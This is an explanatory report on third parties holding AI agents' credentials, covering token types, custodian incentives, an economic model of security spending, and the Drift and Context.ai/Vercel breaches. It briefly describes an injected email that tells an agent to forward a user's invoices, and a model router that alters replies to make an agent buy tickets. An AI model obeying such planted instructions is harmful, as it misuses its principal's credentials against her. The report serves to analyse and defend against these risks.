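# Custody of AI agents' credentials, and keeping custodians under the principal's control

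## What does it mean for someone else to hold an AI agent's credentials?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and software tools carry it out. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts those tools into two groups: some fetch information, such as a web search, and others change something, such as sending an email or running a command. Much of an agent's useful work requires a login. To read a person's mail or pay for a flight, the agent needs a credential, which is anything that lets whoever holds or uses it act under someone's authority at a service. Very often another business keeps that credential, such as the company that sells the agent, a firm that stores tokens for many agents, or a cryptocurrency wallet provider.

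Custody of an agent's credentials involves four parties. The principal is the person or organisation whose authority the agent uses (a "user" if an individual). The agent is the AI system that takes the actions. The custodian is any third party that holds a credential, or can cause its use, on the principal's behalf. The service is the system that accepts the credential, such as a mail provider, a bank, a shop or a blockchain. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace much of the security problem to the fact that one party asks for the task, another chooses the action, a third holds the credentials and a fourth receives the request. One business can also fill two of these roles. For example, a company that runs the agent on its own servers and stores its customers' tokens is the custodian and also controls the agent.

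Suppose a traveller, Ana, wants an agent to arrange her trips. The agent needs access to her mailbox, to find old bookings and pick up confirmations, as well as her airline password and a payment card. *Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example, in which searching the web for a holiday may need no authorisation, but reading a calendar or buying a flight does. It advises against pasting card details into the model's context with an instruction to keep to a budget, because the budget then holds only as long as the model follows the instruction.

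### The kinds of credential

The airline can't tell Ana apart from anyone else who has her password. That person can book and cancel flights, spend her miles, and often change the password and lock her out. Ana can end that person's access by changing the password herself, but this also cuts off every other program she gave it to. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists this problem as one of five objections to sharing passwords with third parties. The other four are that third parties have to store the password, typically in clear text; services have to keep supporting passwords; third parties get far more access than they need, for as long as they like; and a breach at any one of them exposes the password and all the data it protects.

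After a login, the service usually gives the browser a session cookie, a random string that stands in for the password until the session ends. Under *Session Management*, from the US standards agency NIST, a session continues through possession of that secret, and the secret must expire at logout or after a time limit. Someone with the cookie can therefore do most of what the password allows, but for a shorter time. Agents that operate a web browser depend on cookies. South and colleagues criticise OpenAI's Operator, an early agent of this type, for keeping the user's logins as cookies in its browser, which left the user little means of revoking or narrowing the agent's access, or of checking afterwards what it did.

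An API key is a long string that a program attaches to each request. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* classes these keys as bearer credentials, and warns that a key linked to a service account (an account for software) lets a thief do whatever that account can do, while the audit log hides which person was behind it. Deleting a key cancels it, but not always immediately. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, found that some Google servers kept accepting a deleted key for about 23 minutes. Google first declined to fix this, then reopened the report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug. A key's powers can also grow after its owner issues it. Willison (2026) describes developers who had published keys in web pages to display Google Maps. When someone later switched on Google's Gemini models in the same project, those keys gave access to Gemini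 too, and nobody warned the developers. Truffle Security found 2,863 such keys in a public archive of the web.

OAuth, the standard behind most screens that ask whether an app may access an account, lets people grant that access without sharing their passwords. It defines four roles. For Ana's mailbox, Ana is the resource owner, the travel company's software is the client, and Google runs both the authorization server, which issues tokens, and the resource server, which holds the mail.

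1. The company's app sends Ana's browser to Google with a list of scopes, a scope being the set of actions that a token permits.
2. Ana logs in at Google, so the company never sees her password, and agrees or declines.
3. Google gives the company a one-time code, and the company exchanges it for an access token and, if it asked for lasting access, a refresh token.
4. The company sends the access token with every request for mail. The token expires soon, for Gmail usually after an hour.
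5. When it expires, the company presents the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token, whether or not Ana is at her computer.

The refresh token is thus the lasting credential, and Google tells developers to store it. In this scheme the company is the client, and the model that decides which message to open has no role of its own. South and colleagues therefore propose an extra token that names the agent and the tasks its user gave it.

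Ana can cancel a refresh token without changing anything else by withdrawing the app's access in her Google account. The token also stops working if, for instance, it goes unused for six months or the account has too many live tokens, according to *Why has my Gmail account stopped or invalid*, a help page from Nylas, a company that connects software to mailboxes. Changing her Google password also cancels tokens that can read mail, according to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, though programs built with Google's Apps Script keep their access. Logging out does not cancel the token. NIST notes that access and refresh tokens may stay valid long after the user has left the application, and forbids services from treating a token alone as a sign that the user is present.

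A signing key works differently, because the secret never travels. The holder uses a private key to sign a challenge or a transaction, and the service checks the signature against a matching public key. A thief who breaks into the service finds nothing to reuse. Passkeys, the replacement for passwords on many websites, work this way, but they require a human gesture for every login. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, designs an equivalent for agents, so far without a full implementation, in which secure hardware holds a separate key for each service and the service can revoke that key on its own. Cancelling a signing key normally means that the service strikes the public key from the account. On a blockchain nobody is in a position to do that. For an ordinary blockchain account the key is the account, and an owner who suspects a leak has to move the assets elsewhere before the thief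 does. (A smart account, in which code on the chain enforces the spending rules, can allow its owner to replace the key.)

A card can be held as a plain number or as a token. Anyone with Ana's plain card number and its security details can try to spend up to her credit limit, and she cancels the number by asking the issuer for a new card. A token is a substitute number that stands for the card in one setting, and the issuer can cancel it while the card stays in use. Mastercard says its tokens for agents carry permissions and limits that the cardholder sets, and tie each purchase to a particular agent. American Banker's *How agentic commerce redefines AI's role in payments* reports that Visa has a comparable scheme with spending limits, and Biometric Update (2026) describes a Mastercard extension to very small payments between programs, also with limits that software enforces.

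### Permission and possession

Ana has authorised the agent to do certain things, such as find a flight to Lisbon in May for under €300, but the company holds a token that lets it read all her mail. In most systems, the service checks only the token, not what Ana authorised. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (a companion to Hardt's standard of the same main title), define a bearer token as one that anyone who possesses it can use in any way that any other holder can. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) states the general rule for possession-based systems: whoever holds a token may exercise every privilege it carries. Those privileges are not limited to finding Ana's flight. Surapani and colleagues therefore ask whether the right principal authorised this specific action, for this task, at this moment, rather than whether the agent holds a credential.

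*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, recommends that services accept an access token only from a sender who can also prove knowledge of a particular secret. This prevents a thief from using a copied token without the secret. It protects much less against the custodian, which is the rightful sender and knows the secret. The document also recommends giving tokens the fewest privileges the application needs. This limits what a custodian can do, but only as finely as the service's list of scopes permits.

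Theft is therefore only one way credentials can be misused. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes it from an attacker manipulating a legitimate holder: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." A custodian adds a third possibility, that the holder deliberately exceeds its authority. A service that checks only possession cannot tell any of these from ordinary use.

### The confused deputy

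In computer security, a credential holder that is manipulated into misusing its access has long been called a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could tell the compiler where to put debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

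According to Hardy, the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own permission and that of whoever ran it, and had no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred to replace file names with capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it, so that customers could pass the compiler only capabilities they already had. *Proof-of-Continuity* reduces the problem to four conditions, where a privilege (*o*, *r*) is an operation on a resource. A confused deputy occurs when a user lacks (*o*, *r*), a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy performs (*o*, *r*) as a result.

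An AI agent easily meets these conditions. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent, which has access for administrative work, supplies them. The requester need not be a customer. Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent has permission to read an inbox where strangers can leave instructions. Suppose a message in Ana's inbox, disguised as a notice from the airline, tells the agent to forward her last three invoices to some address. The sender has no access to Ana's mail, but the agent does. If the agent complies, every token involved is valid, so Google has no reason to refuse.

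A custodian can also be the deputy. A company that stores tokens for ten thousand customers has to pick the right token for each request, and if one customer's request causes it to use another's token, all four conditions hold. Keeping the tokens away from the model does not remove this danger, because the error can occur in the software that chooses among them.

### Where the credentials sit

Developers' tools still usually keep an agent's credentials on the machine where the agent runs. Ganesan writes that these agents inherit whatever credentials the developer has there, from keys for code repositories to cloud logins. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, which found that 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or similar long-lived tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Ganesan also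 cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid.

| Where the credential sits | Who could act alone |
|---|---|
| The agent's own runtime (the software that launches the model and carries out its calls) | The agent, and any other program on the machine that can read its files or memory |
| The user's device, for example in a password manager or a security chip | The user, and malware that can read the store or get the chip to sign |
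| The agent company's cloud | The company, including any employee or intruder who can reach the stored tokens |
| A credential broker, which keeps the credential and makes the authenticated request for the agent | The broker; the agent can only ask, though it can ask for something harmful |
| A model router, which relays the agent's requests to language-model providers | The router, with any provider keys it holds; it could also alter a model's reply and so steer an agent that holds other credentials |
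| Split among several signers | Nobody, unless one party controls enough of the key shares |
| An enclave, a region of a processor that the machine's operator is not meant to be able to read or alter | The code inside, and so whoever can replace that code or defeat the hardware |

A broker keeps the secret from the agent but holds it itself, so if a third party runs the broker, the principal has a custodian. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test in which agent code named a connector and completed an authenticated call without ever holding a reusable credential. Of the arrangements in the table, this one is most often mistaken for a complete answer.

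The model router is easy to overlook because it may hold nothing of Ana's, but it can still cause her agent to use credentials that the router has never seen. The router passes the model's replies to the agent, which acts on them. If the router replaces a harmless reply with an instruction to buy a ticket, the agent will use Ana's credentials to buy it.

### Five tests, and how Ana fares

Surapani and colleagues hold that an authorisation system exists so that a person can delegate a bounded task, see what came of it, intervene while it runs and contest the result afterwards. With a custodian in the middle, five tests cover most of the same ground and add the question of departure:

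- Approve: does each consequential action need the principal's agreement to that particular action?
- Limit: can the principal set bounds that hold even if the custodian tries to exceed them?
- See: can the principal learn what happened from a record that the custodian cannot edit?
- Revoke: can the principal end the access alone, and how soon does it stop?
- Leave: can the principal move to another custodian, or to none, without losing the accounts or leaving a working credential behind?

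Suppose one company sells Ana the agent, runs it on its own servers and stores all three credentials, with the card as a plain number.

Ana approved the arrangement at Google's consent screen, when she typed in the airline password, and when she entered her card details. Before each booking, the company's app may well show her the fare and wait for her to tap. Google and the airline don't see that tap and would accept the same requests without it, so it protects her from an agent's mistakes only as long as the company's software respects it. Some card issuers ask the cardholder to confirm an online purchase, and that is the only approval request here that could reach Ana without passing through the company. If the issuer emails the confirmation code, though, the company can read it.

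The three credentials differ widely in how much they limit the company. Google enforces the scope of the mail token, so if Ana granted permission only to read, the company cannot use it to send mail as her. The scope still covers her whole mailbox, including messages unrelated to travel. The airline password lets the company do anything her account allows. The card has a credit limit, and a token of the type Mastercard describes would let her set a lower one.

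Ana can see the results of how her credentials are used more easily than the actions themselves. Her card statement comes from the issuer, and her airline account lists her bookings, though it shows them all as made by her. Ganesan lists services' inability to distinguish an agent's actions from its human's as a recurring failure in agent incidents. She can check that the company has access to her mailbox, but she depends largely on the company's own log to learn which messages it opened. If the access scope allows deletion, the company could also delete the airline's confirmations before she reads them.

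She does best on revocation, because she can do all of it without the company's cooperation, though she has to take separate steps at three businesses. She should withdraw the company's access to her mail first, because otherwise it could still ask the airline for a reset link and collect it from her inbox after she changed the airline password. Then she should change that password, replace the card, and give the new card number to every other shop that had the old one.

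To switch to a competitor, Ana mostly has to revoke this company's access and start again. The competitor can't use the existing refresh token, because the authorization server issued it to this company, so Ana has to authorize a new one. She keeps her airline account and mailbox. The company keeps whatever it has already copied: the mail its agent read, her travel history, and her old airline password, which is still dangerous if she used it anywhere else.

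## Why would a custodian's interests differ from its users'?

Ana's travel company has good reason to book her flights properly, because she will stop paying if it doesn't. But her mail token, airline password and card number let it do much more, and some of what it could do would benefit the company, or somebody with power over it, and harm her. Such misuse has four kinds of cause: dishonesty, conflict, neglect and outside pressure.

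Dishonesty here means theft, such as when an employee copies Ana's card number and sells it, or the owners of a wallet provider transfer their customers' coins to themselves. A model router can steal less visibly by running its own requests on keys that customers gave it. Theft brings a one-time gain, and a thief who is discovered usually loses a job or a business, so it mostly tempts people who don't expect to stay, such as a departing employee or the owner of a failing company.

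A custodian can earn money from the access itself, so one with a conflict of interest may plan to stay in business for decades. Unrollme needed access to people's inboxes to help them unsubscribe from unwanted mail. The FTC (2019), the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that Unrollme told people it would not "touch" their personal emails while it shared their electronic receipts with its parent company, Slice Technologies. The receipts could include names, addresses and purchases, and Slice sold purchase information from them. The settlement, which the FTC later finalised, forbids Unrollme to misrepresent how it collects and shares data, according to MediaPost, and requires it to delete some of the stored receipts. A company that disclosed the same sharing could presumably continue it.

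Plaid, which connects financial apps to bank accounts, faced similar accusations. According to American Banker's *Plaid settles class-action lawsuit for $58 million*, the plaintiffs said they had given Plaid their bank logins without realising it, and that Plaid kept the access and used it to mine and sell their transaction data. A federal judge gave final approval to the $58 million settlement in July 2022, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Plaid to Pay $58 Million to Settle Data Privacy Class Action* (2022). Plaid also promised to take only the data an app needs, for example only a routing number if the app needs nothing else.

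Ana's travel company could find other income of this sort. If an airline paid it a commission, it would have a reason to use her card with that airline, much as sponsors give a chatbot's operator a reason to have it recommend their products. The company could also make it hard for her to leave, for example by opening her airline account under an email address it controls.

A negligent custodian doesn't steal or sell credentials, but it saves money on protecting them because most of the damage from a break-in would fall on other people. For instance, the travel company might let every one of its servers read the token database, because separating them would take an engineer a month. The security engineer Ross Anderson describes the general problem in *The Threat*: "when Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure, things break". Moore and Anderson (2011), in *Economics and Internet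 Security*, give the example of banks that encourage customers to bank online. The banks save on branches, while part of the cost of online fraud falls on the customers.

Outside pressure can make even an honest and careful custodian act against its principal's interests. A court can order the custodian to hand over Ana's mail, and may forbid it to tell her. If the custodian goes bankrupt, its creditors may want to sell its customer data. A platform, meaning a large service such as Amazon that stands between users and other businesses, can threaten to shut the custodian out unless it drops a feature or reports what its customers do. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how the head of product at X threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access. It also discusses Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity,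 in which a legal standard is forming that would require the platform's permission as well as the user's.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, analyse such threats as a hold-up problem. Once a user and an agent company have built their work around a platform, the platform can threaten to exclude them and demand a share of the gains. Because both expect this, they invest less in advance, including in compliance, so outside pressure can also lead to neglect. Higher penalties for disloyalty do little against a court order, but it helps if the custodian holds as little as possible that anyone could force it to use or surrender.

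### Hidden action

Ana judges the company mostly by whether the right ticket arrives. The ticket looks the same whether the company's software opened the three messages about her trip or copied her whole mailbox. Economists call this hidden action, and they call the temptation it creates moral hazard. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes moral hazard as arising when a delegate knows things the principal doesn't, or works in ways the principal can't observe, and so can depart from the principal's goals.

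In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) distinguishes what a principal doesn't know before delegating from what it can't observe afterward. An employer may not know how competent a candidate is, and may later be unable to tell whether the employee did the work properly. Watching the employee is expensive, and performance measures can mislead. Kolt applies principal-agent theory to AI agents, but it also fits custodians. Custodians are a more conventional case in one respect, because companies respond to financial rewards and penalties, whereas Kolt doubts that these would change how an AI agent behaves.

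The penalty has to be large enough to deter copying, however. Suppose that copying a mailbox earns the company *g*, that the chance of discovery is *q*, and that discovery would cost the company *D* in fines and lost customers. The company gains by copying whenever *g* > *qD*. Ana's fee does not affect this, because she pays the same for the ticket either way. If copying earns $20 per customer, discovery costs $1,000 per customer and the chance of discovery is 1%, the expected penalty is $10 and the company gains by copying. At a 3% chance, the expected penalty is $30, which is more than it earns by copying. A record of token use that the custodian cannot edit raises *q*, even if only a few customers look at it.

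Asking the custodian is a poor substitute for such a record. When worried customers asked Unrollme about privacy, its support staff repeatedly answered that the company would access their email only to provide its subscription service. According to MediaPost's report on the FTC's complaint, Slice was collecting all of their electronic receipts. More than 35,000 people finished signing up after seeing one of the company's reassurances.

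### How much would a custodian spend on security?

The effect of neglect can be put into a small model. Its figures are invented for illustration and describe no real company. A custodian has *N* clients, each of whom would lose *L* in a breach. It spends *s* on security, and the probability of a breach is *p*₀·exp(−*ks*), where *p*₀ is the risk with no spending and *k* measures how quickly spending reduces it. The custodian bears a share *f* of its clients' losses. Its expected cost is therefore

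*s* + *f*·*N*·*L*·*p*₀·exp(−*ks*).

It should keep spending until another dollar on security saves only a dollar of its own expected losses. Setting the derivative to zero gives *k*·*f*·*N*·*L*·*p*₀·exp(−*ks*) = 1, so its cheapest choice is

*s* = (1/*k*)·ln(*k*·*p*₀·*f*·*N*·*L*),

and the breach probability at that point is 1/(*k*·*f*·*N*·*L*). If the logarithm is negative, the custodian spends nothing.

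Suppose 10,000 clients each have $7,000 at stake, so *N*·*L* is $70 million. Let *p*₀ be 0.2 and *k* be 1 per $1 million, so each extra million removes about 63% of the remaining risk.

| Share of losses the custodian bears (*f*) | Security spending | Breach probability | Expected loss left to the clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.64 million | 1.4% | none |
| 0.5 | $1.95 million | 2.9% | $1.0 million |
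| 0.1 | $0.34 million | 14.3% | $9.0 million |
| 0.05 | nothing | 20% | $13.3 million |

A custodian that bears a tenth of the losses saves $2.3 million on security compared with one that bears them all, and leaves its clients with $9 million in expected losses. Its own expected loss is $1 million in both cases, so the problem would not show in its accounts. Zhang and Xu find a similar result in a model of a user, an agent company and a platform. Even if users have a protected right to delegate, the agent company receives only part of the benefit of reducing risk, so it invests less in safety than would be best for everyone. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that such spillovers may make it rational for American firms in general to underinvest.

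Making a custodian fully liable by contract does not solve the problem, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. A start-up with $5 million in assets bears at most a fourteenth of a $70 million loss, whatever it has promised. In this example, a fourteenth is the share at which the best level of spending falls to zero.

The model leaves out reputation, repeat business and insurance. The first two would add a sum *R*, the future profit that a breach would destroy, to the custodian's share of the clients' losses. With *f* at 0.1 and *R* at $10 million, spending rises to $1.22 million and the risk falls to 5.9%. Lowering the risk to 1.4% would take an *R* of $63 million. If the premium doesn't depend on the custodian's security, insurance weakens the custodian's reason to spend by lowering the share of losses it bears. An insurer that inspects the security and sets the premium accordingly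 restores that reason.

The model also assumes that spending always buys protection, which the history of bank fraud gives some reason to doubt. In *Security Economics*, Anderson recalls wondering why American banks spent less on security than British ones although they bore more of the liability for card fraud. The economist Hal Varian suggested that the reason was moral hazard, since the law shielded British banks, which grew careless and then suffered an epidemic of fraud. The model predicts that the British banks would spend less, but they spent more and got less protection for it, as if low liability had reduced *k* rather than *s*. A custodian's security budget is therefore weak evidence of how well it protects its clients.

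The custodian may not know *p*₀ or *k* either. Moore and Anderson describe a model in which a defender is unsure which of its weak points an attacker will try. Such a defender can rationally protect little at first, wait for an attack, and then repair whatever failed. A token custodian that does this learns what to fix from the first attack, while its clients bear the harm.

### Why do custodians ask for so much access?

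Some customers may give up at each additional consent screen, so a company does better to ask for Ana's whole mailbox at the start than to ask for more access later. Broad access also lets it add features without asking again, and a long-lived refresh token lets its agent watch for price drops overnight. Ana benefits from some of this, but the company has little reason to weigh the added danger properly. Suppose a wider scope adds $1,000 to what each client could lose. At a breach probability of 14.3%, this adds about $143 to the expected loss per client, and a custodian with *f* at 0.1 bears about $14 of it. The custodian will ask for the wider scope if it gains more than $14 per client by doing so, even though each client bears the other $129 or so.

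The available technology also pushes custodians towards broad access. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and access is delegated only once, from one client to one server. Developers who apply it to agents unchanged end up either letting the agent replay the user's own token or giving it a static API key that is far too broad. Both destroy the accountability that made OAuth useful. The paper describes an alternative in which the agent asks the login provider for access, the provider prompts the user on their registered device, and the agent gets a token only after the user approves. When this alternative is available, a custodian that still holds standing access to everything usually does so for its own and its customers' convenience.

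The commercial pressure to neglect security is strongest early in a company's life. Moore and Anderson explain that a firm trying to become the dominant platform has to attract makers of complementary products as well as customers. Strict security would burden those makers, so the firm neglects it at first and adds it after winning the market. A company that wants its agent to work with hundreds of services is in much the same position.

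Storing many clients' tokens together also makes the custodian a more valuable target. In the example, breaking into Ana's laptop yields at most $7,000, while breaking into the custodian yields up to $70 million, which justifies a far more expensive attack. The breaches at Drift and Context.ai show that attackers do target companies of this kind. If the larger potential gain doubles *p*₀ to 0.4, a custodian that bears the full loss spends another $0.69 million and keeps its breach risk at 1.4%. A custodian that bears a twentieth of the loss starts to spend a little, but its risk still rises from 20% to 29%.

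Pooling also lets ten thousand clients pay for a security team that none of them could afford alone. In the model, a custodian that spends anything on security halves its breach probability when it doubles its number of clients, as long as *p*₀ stays the same. So Ana may well be safer with a large custodian than with a password file on her laptop. But if the large custodian fails, all its clients lose their credentials on the same day.

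### Would a platform be a better custodian?

On these figures, the safest custodian would be a large company with a lot to lose, such as Google or Amazon. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) accept that platforms have advantages, including their engineers and security practices, but argue that agents controlled by platforms will serve the platforms. Today's platforms arrange dealings between others, set the terms and take a cut. Kapoor and his colleagues expect agents to follow the same business logic, with far more knowledge of each user. They also think the market is heading this way by default, because platforms already have the users and the workflow data and need a return on billions of dollars of investment in AI, while challengers such as OpenAI want to become platforms themselves.

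Surveillance and lock-in are the parts of the argument that matter most for custody. An agent with all of Ana's logins can combine what her bank, her airline and her employer each see separately. The longer she uses it, the more data it has about her, and the worse any replacement will seem. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a service built around a platform's goals cannot also be a trusted agent for its users.

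Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates" instead, which would act only for their users and could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They acknowledge that the companies making such agents would face the same profit motive and might later stop siding with users. To address this, they suggest measures that would work whatever a company's intentions: open models, public computing power, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from blocking rival agents. Pattison and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the earlier paper, worry that platforms will block outside agents and so push users towards the platforms' own.

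The argument is strongest when the platform holds credentials for other companies' services. If Google's own agent reads Ana's Gmail, no token leaves Google, and Google gains no mail it didn't already have. Giving a travel start-up access to the same mailbox adds a second company that can leak the mail. But Google then keeps an independent record that the start-up has access, whereas with its own agent, Google holds the mail, runs the agent and keeps the log. If Ana also gives Google's agent her airline password, Google becomes a third-party custodian like any other, except that it sees much more of her life. For a principal choosing a custodian, the greater danger is probably neglect with a small independent company and conflict of interest with a platform.

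### Do competition and reputation keep custodians honest?

If Ana can move to a rival, a custodian might behave well without being loyal. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) make this argument precise for AI advisers in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. In their setup, a user consults several AI providers, each trying to steer her decision its own way. Their main assumption is that her interests lie close to some weighted mix of the providers' interests, with no negative weights. They prove that, in equilibrium, she can then do about as well as with a perfectly loyal adviser. For example, a doctor might consult AI models sponsored by rival drug makers. Each model favours its sponsor's drug, but these biases cancel out, leaving a shared interest in treating the patient well. In one version of the setup, the user evaluates every provider and then signs up with the best, which is roughly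 how Ana would choose a custodian.

The result does not carry over to custody. Ana would need to know how well each custodian would treat her, and a trial period would show her only the tickets. The custodians' interests also don't cancel out. Drug makers want doctors to prescribe different drugs, but every travel company can gain from mining mailboxes and saving on security. If they all place a positive value on mining, any combination of their interests with no negative weights also favors it, which is against Ana's interest. For their interests to balance, at least one competitor would have to lose by mining, for instance because its customers pay for privacy and can check that they get it. The providers in the model can also only talk to the user, whereas a custodian can act without her.

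In a later paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) find that competition can serve every user well if providers tailor their conduct to each one. Under the same market condition, it can fail to do so if each provider has to offer everyone a single policy. Custody mostly resembles the second case, since the same vault and terms of service cover all ten thousand clients. A large organisation may be able to negotiate its own terms, but Ana cannot.

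Competition can make security worse. Moore and Anderson apply the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to security products. In such a market, buyers who cannot judge quality refuse to pay extra for it, so vendors spend on marketing instead and bad products drive out good ones. Certification is the usual remedy, but vendors have repeatedly gamed schemes such as the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT security.

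A custodian's reputation suffers only if people find out what happened and can identify who was responsible. Customers often notice theft, but if Ana's card number appears on a criminal website, she may not know which of the several companies that stored it is to blame. Customers may never discover that a custodian has mined their data. Moore and Anderson note that many firms do not report attacks for fear of damage to their reputation and share price. Breach disclosure laws help, but they do not reveal misuse by the custodian itself.

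A bad reputation must also stay attached to whoever earned it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a reputation system for AI agents fails if an agent can return under a new identity. A company can similarly close and reopen under another name, which is easier for a small token vault than for Google.

Independent ratings could supply some of the missing information. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*, a project with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, plans an open rating service that will test how loyal agents are to their users in isolated test environments. Such tests could reveal an agent that favours a sponsor's airline, but would not reveal an employee who copies the token database or a company that sells its customers' receipts after the agent has finished its work.

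## What happened when companies holding agents' tokens were broken into?

An honest custodian can still lose its clients' credentials to a thief. Public accounts cover two such thefts almost from start to finish. In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Salesloft, which makes sales software, to copy other companies' customer records. Salesloft held the tokens for its AI chat agent, Drift. In March 2026, attackers stole tokens from Context.ai, a small maker of AI office software, and used one of them to get into Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses.

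### The theft of Drift's tokens

Companies use Salesloft's AI chatbot, Drift, to talk to visitors on their websites and pass promising ones to the sales staff. Drift records those visitors in Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records, so it needs lasting access to each client's Salesforce account. Salesloft kept the tokens for this access in Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services. According to Krebs on Security's *The Ongoing Fallout from a Breach at AI Chatbot Maker Salesloft* (2025), it also held tokens for other services its customers had connected, including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

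An administrator at each client had authorised the Salesforce connection on the organisation's behalf, and that consent covered everything Drift did afterwards. The thieves later queried accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, so the connection's scope included at least those four. Salesloft held refresh tokens as well as access tokens, so the access lasted until someone cancelled it.

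The break-in started months before anyone used those tokens. Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the web page for its security notices, carries the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned investigation firm that Salesloft hired. Mandiant dates the intrusion from 22 March 2025 and gives this sequence:

1. Between March and June, the attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it stored its program code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and looked for secrets.
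2. They moved into Drift's AWS environment and copied the OAuth tokens of Drift's customers.
3. From 8 to 18 August, they presented those tokens to Salesforce and exported data.

How the attackers got into GitHub is still unclear. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained it. Mandiant reports in its final summary that they used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens, but does not explain how they got the tokens.

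Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers counted the records of each type in the customers' accounts, then exported them in bulk. They then searched the copies for AWS keys, passwords, and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage company. Support cases are a good place to look because people paste passwords and error logs into them when they ask for help. The attackers deleted their export jobs to hide their activity, but Salesforce's logs survived.

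Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, was one of the victims. The attackers exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce. Cloudflare searched the same data and found 104 of its own API tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them, but replaced them all.

Salesloft announced a problem on 20 August, five months after the first intrusion and twelve days after the data theft began. It asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security points out, gave no hint that anyone had stolen the tokens. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was a victim. Salesloft also told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. But on 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had used tokens for another feature, Drift Email, to read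 a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August. Google then advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored there as compromised.

Several parties could cancel the credentials, depending on the type:

- Salesloft and Salesforce together revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August.
- Google revoked the Drift Email tokens.
- By 5 September, Salesloft had also replaced the client keys with which Drift identified itself to other services, which invalidated the remaining OAuth tokens.
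- Where a customer had given Drift an API key, only the customer could cancel it, in the settings of the service that issued it.

A customer's administrator could have disconnected Drift from Salesforce at any time, but until 20 August had no reason to.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". Salesloft says it notified everyone affected, but it has not published a total.

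### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The suite's agents could write documents and use OAuth tokens to act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer, but its Google Workspace settings apparently let an employee grant this access. In the Drift case each organisation had chosen the product, whereas here a single employee could give Context.ai access to a Vercel account.

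In March 2026, attackers broke into Context.ai's AWS environment and copied some users' tokens. According to Vercel (2026), they used a Vercel employee's token to take over that person's Google Workspace account, then entered the employee's Vercel account through it. From there they reached an internal Vercel system, where they listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. These are settings that a hosted program reads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and API keys. Vercel has not explained in more detail how the attackers moved from the Google account to its own systems.

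Vercel was therefore a custodian too, and how it stored the variables determined what the attackers could take. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading it back later. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) criticises Vercel for leaving this protection off by default, so that developers had to turn it on for each secret. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, told customers that the company encrypts all variables in storage, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). Encryption did not protect the unmarked variables, because the attackers had reached the Vercel systems that could decrypt them.

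Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March, hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer and shut down the consumer product. It did not discover that tokens had been stolen until April, when Vercel contacted it, and the people whose tokens were stolen had no warning in the meantime. Shutting down a server does not invalidate tokens that have already been copied. Google later deleted the account behind Context.ai's app, according to a researcher quoted by Help Net Security, but the date the stolen tokens stopped working is not public.

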